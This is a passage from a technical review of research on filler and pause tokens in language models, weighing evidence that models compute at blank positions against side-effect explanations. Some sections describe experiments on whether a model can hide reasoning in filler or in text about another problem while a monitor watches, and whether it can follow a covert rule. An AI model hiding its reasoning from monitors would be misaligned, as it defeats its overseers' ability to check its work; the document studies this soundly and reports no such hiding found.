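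Other designs change what enters the network at the extra positions. In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), each extra position receives the previous hidden vector instead of a fixed embedding, so it no longer holds a blank token. Ramji and colleagues (cited by Baherwani and colleagues) train a model to reason in abstract tokens that people can't interpret. These tokens aren't blank either, because the model can choose different ones for different problems.

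Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* that pauses can improve a model even if it does no useful work at them. They inserted pauses between the steps of written solutions and fine-tuned models on the result, without training the models to predict the pauses. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.5% to 66.1% in Qwen3-8B and from 27.1% to 33.4% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. More than half of the Llama model's gain came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

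Kim and colleagues think the pauses mainly affect what the model forgets and learns during fine-tuning. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer on number sequences that followed one set of rules, then on sequences that followed another. It learned the new rules equally well with and without pauses. Its loss on the old rules ended up near 6 without pauses but near 1.5 with them. Their theoretical analysis offers a reason, which is that training on text with pauses has less effect on the network's predictions for text without them if the two look different enough to the network.

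They also used linear probes to see what a 600-million-parameter Qwen model stored at the full stop just before each pause. A probe could recover the result of the current reasoning step 28.2% of the time, compared with 13.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the next step's result 10.4% of the time, compared with 6.2%. Normally the activation at a full stop is used to predict the first word of the next sentence. When a pause follows, the activation isn't needed for that prediction and may come to represent the solution more broadly.

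Here the added information is at an ordinary full stop, not at the blank. (The model may not have used that information at all, because the probes read the last layer, which later positions can't attend to.) So a model can gain from training with pauses even if the pauses hold nothing useful. This doesn't explain the larger gains from pause pretraining, most of which depended on having pauses when the model answered. But it means an experimenter should test a pause-trained model without its pauses before crediting the pauses with computation.

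### Training a large model to use filler

Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to teach Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler. The model could write its own filler before answering, choosing from types such as counting numbers, colours and the NATO alphabet ("alpha bravo charlie"). They told it in the prompt that it could encode reasoning in its choice, and rewarded it only when its answer was exactly right.

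On four-digit multiplication, the model settled on NATO words, colours and fruits after about 30 training steps. On problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, its preferences were still shifting late in training. These strong preferences seem to have had little to do with accuracy. After 114 training steps on multiplication, NATO words lowered the model's accuracy by 1.7 points, while counting numbers raised it by 2.0 points.

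The training set-up may explain this, because Baherwani and colleagues applied the reward only to the answer tokens, so no term in the loss favoured one filler over another. Training could still change the choice of filler, since the same weights produce the filler and the answer, but such a change may be a side effect of learning to multiply.

Filler helped pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight sampled answers is right, slightly more than pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer. On multiplication, pass@8 was only 1.07 points higher than when sampling without filler. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that the model may explore several candidate answers at the filler positions. They acknowledge that a simpler explanation is enough, which is that different fillers make the eight answers more varied and so more likely to include a correct one.

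Reinforcement learning raised the model's multiplication accuracy from 42.0% to 66.5% when it answered without examples or filler. But a final test on 10,000 problems found no significant advantage from filler. The model scored 73.19% without it, 73.62% when the experimenters supplied random numbers as filler, and 73.30% when the model wrote them itself.

In a variant of the experiment with two school mathematics problems, a correct second answer earned a reward minus a penalty for the share of the reasoning spent on the second problem. The model could have hidden some of that work in its reasoning about the first problem. When a monitor checked for this, the model wrote more about the first problem, which reduced the second problem's share. Deleting the reasoning about the first problem didn't reduce accuracy on the second, so the model hadn't stored anything there that it needed for the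 second answer.

Supervised fine-tuning failed too. Baherwani and colleagues collected filler sequences from Claude Opus 4.5, which does benefit from filler, and trained Qwen3-235B to imitate them. The filler was either dots or counting numbers. They trained on the whole output or only the answer, and used all the problems or only those Opus had solved. Qwen's accuracy improved equally with and without filler.

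The 3SUM results would lead one to expect this. If Opus computes anything at the filler positions, it does so in its activations, and the text it passes on is the same row of numbers or dots for every problem. Qwen had no written partial products to learn from, whereas the 3SUM model had written pair sums. Adding partial products to the training mixture would be a natural next test, especially since multiplication splits readily into parts that a model can compute in parallel.

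Despite these failures, Qwen3-235B can gain from some filler. Before the reinforcement learning, NATO words raised its multiplication accuracy by 2.9 points and the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" raised it by 3.5, although nobody had trained it to use either.

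## Do language models gain from filler they were never trained to use?

The earliest tests suggested that language models don't gain from filler they weren't trained to use. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced commercial models' written reasoning with rows of dots. According to Brauer and colleagues, the dots brought no benefit. The 3SUM experiments a year later were consistent with this result, since small transformers learned to use dots only when their training included suitable written steps.

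Some newer models do gain. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported in 2025 that recent frontier models solve more mathematics problems without a chain of thought when filler comes before the answer. Baherwani and colleagues note that repeating the question also worked in Greenblatt's tests. A repeated question isn't strictly filler, because its content is relevant to the problem. It also lets the model use the later words of the question when it processes the early ones again, which the causal mask prevents on the first reading.

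### Chains of facts

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on questions that chain facts together, such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death?" To answer this two-hop question, the model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. A three-hop question adds one more fact.

A model may answer such questions correctly because it saw the first and last items together in its training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

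Greenblatt used only real facts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of his two-hop questions and 34% of his three-hop questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5. Gemini's three-hop score appears to be a score with filler, since Brauer and colleagues also report 34% for Gemini 3 Pro with 300 counting tokens, and 18% without them.

Filler nearly doubled the score on a chain of dependent steps, which is surprising because blank tokens add parallel computation but hardly any sequential steps. A large model may already have enough layers to do three recalls in sequence, in which case filler could make each recall more reliable without making the chain any longer.

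### Four tasks

Brauer and colleagues tested two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of question:

- **One fact plus a number.** "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Mozart died at 35, so the answer is 128.
- **Two facts.** The question about tungsten and carbon is one of these.
- **A letter in a name.** One question asks for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The capital is Chandigarh, so the answer is "h".
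- **A system of equations.** If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? Here da is 81, so the answer is 164. The prompt also defines variables that have nothing to do with the answer.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler → filler (%) | Kimi K2, no filler → filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54 → 72 | – |
| Two facts | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Letter in a name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
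| System of equations | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

Kimi K2 got an easier version of the equations, with smaller constants and no multiplication by 3, so its scores on that task aren't comparable with DeepSeek V3's.

Without filler, DeepSeek V3 got 46% of the sums wrong on the one-fact questions, even though the researchers had first removed every fact that it couldn't recall at least three times out of four. Most of the failures therefore came from the difficulty of recalling the fact and adding to it without writing anything down, not from missing knowledge.

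On the two-fact questions, DeepSeek V3 gained only three points, but the filler changed many more answers. Filler made of counting numbers turned 9% of answers from wrong to right. If the net gain was about three points, roughly 6% must have gone from right to wrong.

The equations gave the largest gain, which was statistically significant at every filler length for both models. The task requires no recall of facts and its steps depend on one another, so it isn't obvious why extra width would help. But four arithmetic steps are few for a model with 61 layers, and the harder part may be finding the relevant variable among the others, which extra positions could help with.

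Large models don't always gain from filler. Qwen3 480B improved from 43% to 47% on the letter questions and not at all on addition. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 gained without reinforcement learning for written reasoning, so such training doesn't seem to be necessary. It doesn't remove the effect, since Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, still improved with filler when an empty think block suppressed its reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact questions and from 31% to 46% on equations.

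### Length, order and position

DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the one-fact questions rose with the length of the filler and levelled off at about 72% with 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters. Much longer filler made it worse again. (These lengths count items, not tokens. In this model's vocabulary, a dot with its space is one token and a counting number such as "5" is two.)

Dots, numbers in counting order and letters in alphabetical order worked about equally well. Shuffling the numbers or letters removed about 10 points of the 18-point gain. Shuffling doesn't change the tokens or the number of positions, so the gain can't depend only on the number of extra positions. Perhaps an irregular sequence distracts the model or takes more work to process.

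Filler before the question brought no gain on any of these tasks, as expected given the causal mask. Baherwani and colleagues found the same with Claude Opus 4.5, using the repeated word "pause" as filler. The first two rows of changes in the table compare filler in the two places.

| Filler for Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplication, change (points) | Arithmetic, change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| After the question | +8.9 | +6.7 |
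| Before the question | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| After the question, with no mention of it in the instructions | +9.0 | +5.9 |
| After the question, written by the model | +10.2 | +7.7 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the changes in the second row could be noise. The third row shows that the model didn't need to be told to expect filler.

Models can also write the filler themselves. Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5 examples of filler followed by an answer and told it not to reason in words. It followed the format in 927 of 1,300 attempts, and in most of the others it skipped the dots and answered immediately. In the attempts that followed the format, its accuracy on equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting numbers. The questions in these attempts might have been easier than those in the excluded ones, but the best score is almost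 the same as the 46% the model reached with prefilled filler.

### Thirteen models

Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models on multiplying two four-digit numbers and on nested arithmetic. Each nested problem has five to seven operations in the style of ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % gives the remainder after division. Each prompt included ten solved examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. They used the same 1,000 problems of each type throughout.

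| Model | Arithmetic, no filler (%) | Change (points) | Multiplication, no filler (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | +30.0 | 65.7 | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | +11.2 | 71.8 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | +8.7 | 61.0 | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | +10.7 | 96.0 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | +3.0 | 33.2 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | +0.1 | 98.5 | +1.5 |
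| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | −1.8 | 70.6 | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | −0.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | −2.9 | 99.3 | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | +0.6 | 77.0 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | +0.2 | 31.5 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | +1.5 | 42.2 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | −1.3 | 69.6 | −0.4 |

*The provider doesn't allow prefilling.

On nested arithmetic, only Claude and Gemini models clearly gained. None of the seven models with public weights gained more than 1.5 points there, although four of them gained at least three points on multiplication. This partly fits the theory, because nested operations have to be done in sequence and the parts of a multiplication don't. But Claude Opus 4.5 gained slightly more on the nested problems than on multiplication, so the theory doesn't predict for every model which task will benefit more.

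Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model needs some ability at a task before filler can help. This may be true at the extremes, as Qwen3.5-397B scored 0% on multiplication with every kind of filler when it had no solved examples. But low ability can't explain every case where filler fails to help. DeepSeek V3 started at 31% on systems of equations and doubled its score with filler, while DeepSeek V3.2 started at 34.5% on nested arithmetic and gained nothing. Kimi K2.5 gained 15 points on the equations and nothing on the nested problems. The type of task evidently matters too, although the filler and the prompts also differed between the two studies.

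GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve on either task, so we can't conclude much from its small gains about whether it can use filler. Testing stronger models will require harder questions.

### The 30-point gain of Claude Opus 4.6

The most striking number in the table is one of the least reliable. Without prefilling, the researchers couldn't stop Claude Opus 4.6 from writing out its reasoning. It did so in about 90% of its outputs when they asked it for counting numbers, and they discarded those outputs. Models tend to reason openly on harder problems, so the remaining outputs were probably answers to easier ones.

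The published margins of error suggest that about 400 of the 1,000 problems were left for the score without filler and about 80 for the score with filler. The two scores therefore come from different sets of problems, and the set with filler is probably easier.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how large this effect can be, because it does allow prefilling. When it wrote its own counting filler, it reasoned openly in 61% of outputs and scored 67.4% on the rest. Prefilling the start of the answer almost eliminated the open reasoning, and the score fell to 58.3%, so selection had added about nine points. For Opus 4.6, one set-up lowered the share of open reasoning from 90% to 68%, and the score dropped from 90.7% to 80.8%. It might have dropped further if the researchers had been able to stop the open reasoning altogether.

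The seven-point gain of Opus 4.6 on multiplication looks more trustworthy. Its margins of error suggest that the researchers kept nearly all the problems.

### Which filler works best

No kind of filler is best for every model. Filler made of counting numbers gave Claude Opus 4.5 its largest gains, and none of the 17 types lowered its accuracy. Random tokens helped it with nested arithmetic but not with multiplication. Every type helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped it with nested arithmetic.

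Solved examples in the prompt can reverse the ranking of filler types. On multiplication without examples, 13 of the 17 types lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy at one filler length, and the average change across all 17 was a drop of 1.8 points. With ten examples, all 17 types raised accuracy, by 2.1 points on average. The types that did the most harm without examples, including random numbers and digits of pi, gave the largest gains with ten.

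This may be because random numbers after a multiplication problem look like part of the problem. Ten examples where the numbers don't affect the answer could teach the model to ignore their content. Words such as animal names would cause less confusion to begin with.

Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication with ten examples and no filler when the researchers ran it on their own machines. Using lists of animals, fruits or colours as filler reduced this to almost zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote very long outputs. The best filler, Fibonacci numbers, added only 1.5 points. The same model scored 99.3% without filler through a commercial service, so how a provider runs a model can affect its score far more than the best filler did.

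### A second task alongside the first

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps a model follow a hidden rule while it multiplies. The system prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with counting numbers as filler. Its accuracy on even products didn't fall. Filler made no significant difference with two harder rules, which depended on the remainder after division by 3 or 7.

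This is a weaker test of hidden computation than it might seem. A product is odd only when both factors are odd, so the model can apply the rule by checking two final digits without multiplying. The score also covers only the problems that call for "N/A", so a model could reach 100% by always writing "N/A". Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on the same rule but became much worse at the multiplication problems it was supposed to answer.

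### Smaller models

If only the largest recent models could use filler, that would explain the negative results of 2023. Jang and colleagues found gains in much smaller ones. They tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, without solved examples, and inserted between 16 and 8,192 spaces, newlines, tabs, full stops, dashes or padding tokens. The largest gain, 12.4 points, was in the smallest model, SmolLM2. These are the results with spaces on ARC, a set of school science questions:

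| Model | No filler (%) | 64 spaces (%) | 256 spaces (%) | 2,048 spaces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 42.7 | 53.0 | 52.9 | – |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 74.9 | 73.9 | 74.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 78.6 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 92.2 | 92.2 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 95.2 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 36.8 |

Jang and colleagues think the extra positions make up for SmolLM2's small number of parameters. But Gemma, the next smallest, got slightly worse with 64 spaces, and the Qwen models had little room to improve. The 12.4 points are also the best result from many combinations of token and length, so part of them may be luck.

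Unlike the arithmetic in the other studies, most of these questions ask for a fact or a judgment, and the researchers scored a model by which answer letter it made most probable. A model that scores 43% on four-option questions may be bad at linking its knowledge to the right letter. Spaces might help with that even if the model does no calculation at them.

Too much filler sharply lowered some models' scores. With 2,048 spaces, Llama did about as well as guessing, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its score. Jang and colleagues attribute such drops to the rarity of long repetitions in training text. Filler also worked better just before the word "Answer:" than after it, because after a long row of spaces a model is likely to predict another space.

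### Across many benchmarks

The studies so far used tasks on which filler seemed likely to show an effect. Baherwani and colleagues, for example, chose short problems so that filler would add proportionally more computation. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task frontier models can complete without a chain of thought, tested filler more broadly. Averaged over all its benchmarks, filler had practically no effect at any length. Few individual benchmarks showed a significant effect, and on one of them filler made models significantly worse.

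Repeating the question did help GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models moderately. *Think Fast* takes this difference between repetition and filler as a sign that models without a chain of thought benefit from processing the question again, but don't generally lack the kind of computation that filler provides.

The two sets of results are compatible because filler helps mainly on short questions whose parts the model can already handle separately, and these are a small share of what people ask models to do. Adding 100 dots to a 20-token question gives the model six times as many token positions, but adding them to a 2,000-token question gives it only 5% more. Filler also can't supply a fact the model never learned or the sequential computation that a long argument requires.

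### Compared with written reasoning

Baherwani and colleagues describe the gains from filler as small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems. They chose four-digit multiplication because most models solve over 90% of three-digit problems without reasoning, while five-digit problems are too hard for frontier models to solve that way. A ten-point gain in this narrow range of difficulty is a real improvement, but it doesn't give a model a new ability.

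The one-fact questions allow a rough comparison between filler and written reasoning. Once DeepSeek V3 has written that Mozart died at 35, it only has to add 93. It usually recalls the facts in this test correctly, so written reasoning would probably bring its score close to 100%. Filler raised the score from 54% to 72%, about two fifths of the way there. On the two-fact questions, where the model reached only 24%, filler closed almost none of the gap.

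The difference is even larger on problems that need many steps. With an empty think block, Qwen3-8B lost most of its accuracy on AIME problems, even though it could still do some reasoning in its visible response.

Filler takes less time than written reasoning because a model can process a whole row of prefilled dots at once, but has to write its reasoning one token at a time. Baherwani and colleagues expect this to give developers a reason to train models to make better use of filler.

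### Why would an untrained model use filler?

Nobody has established why ordinary training should prepare a model for rows of dots, so the explanations here are conjectures.

Training may indirectly teach models to use filler. When a model predicts a word badly, the correction also affects the computation at earlier positions that contributed to the prediction, so training favours activations that help with later words as well as the next one. Ordinary text contains many tokens that are easy to predict and leave capacity for other work. In a table of contents, for instance, a row of dots often separates a chapter title from its page number. A model might learn to use those dots to prepare for the number, and then do something similar with dots in a prompt.

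The model may also need no special skill to benefit from filler. If it recalls tungsten's atomic number again at each dot, and each attempt is unreliable, the final position could combine several attempts into a clearer result.

Jang and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-2, a 13-billion-parameter model, saved throughout its training. For most of pretraining, adding 64 newlines made the model worse at ARC questions. The newlines stopped hurting and began to help slightly only towards the end. After further training to follow instructions, the model scored about one point higher with them at every stage tested. This suggests that the benefit depends on something the model learns late, though it could be learning to tolerate odd prompts rather than to compute with the newlines.

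Models also seem to gather context at punctuation marks, which have little meaning of their own. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a Gemma model and a DeepSeek model on logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set activations to zero at chosen positions, one layer at a time. In the later layers of GPT-2, the model still answered well when they kept only the activations at the full stops and the question mark.

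They also ran the reverse test, removing only the punctuation. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good performance. The same was true of one of the DeepSeek model's 24 layers and none of Gemma's.

The question mark is probably weaker evidence than the full stops. It comes at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, so the late layers would need that position whatever token was there. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from a different text, such as the full stop after "Ben is purple", and then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In GPT-2, the swap worked best at layer 4, which suggests that the full stop holds some of the content of the sentence before it.

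So a token can collect information about earlier text even though nobody trained the model to use it that way. This makes the use of filler more plausible but falls far short of explaining it. The effect was strongest in GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that isn't among those known to gain from filler. Storing part of a sentence at the full stop that follows it is also easier than recalling two atomic numbers and adding them, because the model has just read the sentence.

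An experimenter could test the role of training text more directly by pretraining two small models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text without its long runs of dots, dashes and spaces. If only the first model gained from filler, it would probably have learned to use filler from those runs. If both gained equally, the benefit would more likely come from how transformers process any extra position.

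## Is the gain from filler computation or a side effect of a longer prompt?

Adding a hundred dots to a prompt gives a model a hundred extra positions for computation. The dots also take a share of the attention, move the answer further from the question and make the prompt look unusual. Any of these side effects might raise accuracy even if the model doesn't use the dots to work out the answer.

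### Slashes before the question

The most detailed argument for a side effect comes from Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*. They put a row of slashes between the system prompt and the question, then let the models write out their reasoning. Because of the causal mask, the slashes couldn't hold anything about the question. Average accuracy over five runs still rose in all six models:

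| Model | MATH-500 without slashes (%), and change with them (points) | AIME 2024 without slashes (%), and change with them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 63.9 (+2.0) | 14.4 (+3.1) |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 72.3 (+2.3) | 23.1 (+0.2) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 52.7 (+0.4) | 3.2 (+1.2) |
| DeepSeek-Math, 7B | 39.5 (+2.6) | 7.8 (+4.5) |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 41.8 (+0.3) | 7.9 (+2.0) |
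| Qwen2.5, 32B | 81.3 (+0.4) | 17.6 (+5.2) |

Their explanation starts with how an attention head divides its attention. Suppose a query matches the original tokens with scores $s_j$, and those tokens have values $v_j$. The head returns

$$o = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

Slashes with scores $t_i$ and values $u_i$ add new terms to both sums. With $F = \sum_i e^{t_i}$, the output becomes

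$$o' = \frac{Z}{Z+F}\,o + \frac{1}{Z+F}\sum_i e^{t_i} u_i = \lambda o + b$$

In the first layer, every slash has the same embedding and therefore the same value $u$, so $b = (1-\lambda)u$. If fifty slashes each receive 0.2% of the attention, they receive 10% in total. The output is then $0.9\,o + 0.1\,u$, which is the original output shrunk by 10% and shifted in a fixed direction.

This output then reaches the feedforward network, where an activation function turns many numbers into values close to zero. Shi and colleagues argue that the scaling and the shift both spread out the function's inputs, so that fewer results end up near zero. For the scaling, they write the variance of one input $z$ as

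$$\mathrm{Var}[z(\lambda+\Delta\lambda)] \approx \mathrm{Var}[z(\lambda)] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,g)\,\Delta\lambda + \mathrm{Var}(g)\,(\Delta\lambda)^2$$

where $g$ is the rate at which $z$ changes with $\lambda$. The last term always increases the variance, but the middle one can reduce it. The increase is certain only if $|\Delta\lambda|$ is greater than $2|\mathrm{Cov}(z,g)|/\mathrm{Var}(g)$, and a short row of slashes may not change $\lambda$ that much. The argument about $b$ also has a gap. Shi and colleagues treat it as random noise with a mean of zero, although by their own account it is nearly the same vector each time, and a constant adds no variance.

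Shi and colleagues' measurements are more convincing than the proof. Adding filler made near-zero activations rarer and large ones more common in the first layer of three models. Digits, operators and conjunctions normally have more near-zero activations than other tokens, and Shi and colleagues suggest that activating these tokens more strongly helps a model reason.

The researchers then tried to produce the same benefit without any slashes. Their Activation Redistribution Module (ARM) finds near-zero activations in the first layer's feedforward network and moves each one away from zero by a random amount.

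| Model and test | Unchanged (%) | Meaningless tokens (%) | ARM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MATH-500 | 72.4 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 43.0 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

ARM adds no positions, so if these gains are real, they don't require extra positions. But the similar scores don't prove that slashes and ARM work the same way. A random change of similar size in another layer might have done just as well, and Shi and colleagues used different ARM settings for different benchmarks.

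The gains may also be partly luck. In one comparison, Shi and colleagues tried each kind of token at several lengths and reported the best result. Slashes raised the smallest Qwen model's MATH-500 score from 63.6% to 66.8%, while question marks lowered it to 58.2%. Llama's MATH-500 score without added tokens ranges from 35.4% to 43.0% across their tables, so its 0.3-point gain is weak evidence of an effect.

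Even if the explanation is right, it applies poorly to filler after the question. Tokens can't attend to anything that follows them, so dots after "tungsten plus carbon" don't change the activations at those words. The dots can only affect one another and the few tokens of "Answer:". Dots in few-shot examples come before the real question, so they could still affect how the model processes it. But then dots placed directly before the question should help too, and they brought no gain on any of the tasks that Brauer and colleagues tested.

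### Attention sinks

The attention weights in a head must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. In most trained transformers, much of it goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) examined sequences of 4,096 tokens and found that, above the two lowest layers, the last position often gave more than half of its attention to the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

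*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token is well placed to act as an attention sink because every later position can attend to it, while the causal mask keeps later text from affecting it. The first token also has an unusually small value vector, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), so attending to it adds little to the residual stream. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful to a model.

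Dots might act as extra attention sinks. In the formula for the slashes, $u$ would then be close to zero, and the head's output would shrink to about $\lambda o$. This could help if the head would otherwise add irrelevant information.

Filler dots draw attention away from the question. In DeepSeek V3, the answer position gives at most 15.8% of its attention to the question without filler. With filler, this falls to 3–4% in the same layer, while ten dots receive 13% and a hundred receive 18%. These figures are consistent with the dots being attention sinks, which only absorb spare attention, but also with the dots holding useful results. Brauer and colleagues reject the sink explanation because transplanting the dots' keys and values between questions can change the answer, which shouldn't happen if the dots are only sinks.

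### Cutting the filler off from the question

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether filler has to draw on the question to help. They gave Qwen3-235B four-digit multiplication problems followed by counting numbers as filler, with no solved examples. In one condition, they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them. The answer could still attend to the question and the filler.

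Accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with blocked filler, whose positions can attend only to one another. Those positions hold the same content whatever the two factors are, so work on the problem there can't explain the gain. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from a change in attention or in the tokens' positions instead.

They also blocked narrower parts of the prompt, again without solved examples:

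| What the filler couldn't attend to | No filler (%) | Ordinary filler (%) | Blocked filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before it | 41.8 | 47.2 | 48.8 |
| The question | 42.1 | 50.4 | 49.5 |
| The rest of the filler | 42.0 | 50.8 | 48.1 |
| The system prompt | 40.2 | 48.7 | 47.9 |

The scores without filler are about 15 points lower than the 57.3% in the main test, so something in the set-up must have differed. Even so, the gain from filler survived every block in both sets of results. Baherwani and colleagues note that accuracy fell more when they blocked the rest of the filler than when they blocked the question, which could mean that the filler tokens build on one another. But the scores for ordinary filler, which should differ only by chance, range from 47.2% to 50.8%, and that 3.6-point spread is larger than the biggest drop from any block, 2.7 points.

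With ten solved examples and random numbers as filler, the result was similar. Accuracy was 64.3% without filler, 66.4% with ordinary filler and 68.4% when the filler couldn't attend to anything earlier.

This is the best evidence that filler can help without carrying computation, but it comes from one task and from a model that benefits little from filler. Blocking the filler in DeepSeek V3 on systems of equations would be especially informative, because the model's weights are public and its gain on that task is large enough to measure clearly.

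### Distance and length

Filler also increases the distance between the question and the answer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) isolated the effect of distance by placing tokens between the evidence and a question, then preventing the model from attending to those tokens. The model could use the same text as before, only further apart. With 30,000 hidden tokens, performance fell by at least 7.9% in both a Llama and a Mistral model.

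Hiding tokens from a model can itself lower accuracy, though. In a test with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports accuracy of 96% to 99% when the model could attend to the filler and only 48% to 54% when it couldn't. Models don't encounter long gaps between positions in training, so hidden filler isn't equivalent to visible but irrelevant text. If accuracy drops when an experimenter hides dots from the answer position, the cause might therefore be the gap rather than the loss of information the dots held.

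Both studies found that changing the distance hurts performance at lengths far beyond the ten to a few hundred tokens used in most filler experiments. Neither finding is evidence that a small shift would improve arithmetic. An experimenter could test this by removing the dots but giving "Answer:" the same position numbers it would have had with them.

Length alone also poorly explains the gains from repeating a prompt. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that repetition improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and made none worse. On one task the researchers designed, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help. But the models dated from early 2025 or before, so newer ones might respond differently to the full stops.

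Baherwani and colleagues gave each of their 17 filler types about the same number of tokens. On multiplication with ten examples, the gains in Qwen3-235B had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across types, compared with 2.9 without examples. The uniform gains suggest that the filler's content hardly mattered once the examples had established a pattern, but they can't show whether the benefit came from extra computation or from a general effect on attention.

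### The same tokens in a different order

Shuffling the filler removed more than half of DeepSeek V3's gain on one-fact questions. Shuffling leaves the value vectors $u_i$ in the first-layer formula unchanged, although their weights may shift slightly. If those vectors caused the gain, shuffling should have had little effect.

Shi and colleagues found that repeating the word "he" 55 times improved performance, while adding a random sentence reduced it. They attribute the difference to the similar value vectors of repeated tokens. But counting numbers and the alphabet, which consist of different tokens, helped DeepSeek V3 about as much as dots did.

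The order of the filler also mattered when Qwen3-235B counted the variables in a piece of code. Animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit of animal names, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

So the first-layer shift can't fully explain the effect of filler after the question. But order effects don't prove that the model computes at the filler, because an irregular sequence could distract the model, or the first few filler tokens could influence how it treats the rest.

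### A change in how the model answers

Filler can also push a model into a different style of response. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, stopped giving short answers to multiplication problems when the filler consisted of words. These were the changes from its score of 90.6% with ten examples and no filler:

| Filler | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | +1.5 |
| Dots | +1.4 |
| Counting numbers | −1.4 |
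| Random numbers | −16.0 |
| The word "pause", repeated | −78.9 |
| US states | −89.7 |
| Animals, fruits or NATO words | −90.6 |

Baherwani and colleagues also mixed animal names into Fibonacci numbers. When the names made up at least a quarter of the mixture, the outputs became so long that the server timed out, so we can infer almost nothing about the model's ability to multiply from a score near zero here.

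Filler could also raise a model's score without improving its arithmetic. If the model sometimes replies in the wrong format, filler might make it follow the examples more closely. Prefilling "Answer:" makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. An experimenter could check by counting malformed replies separately from properly formatted wrong numbers. If filler mostly reduced the second kind of error, better formatting would be an unlikely explanation for the gain.

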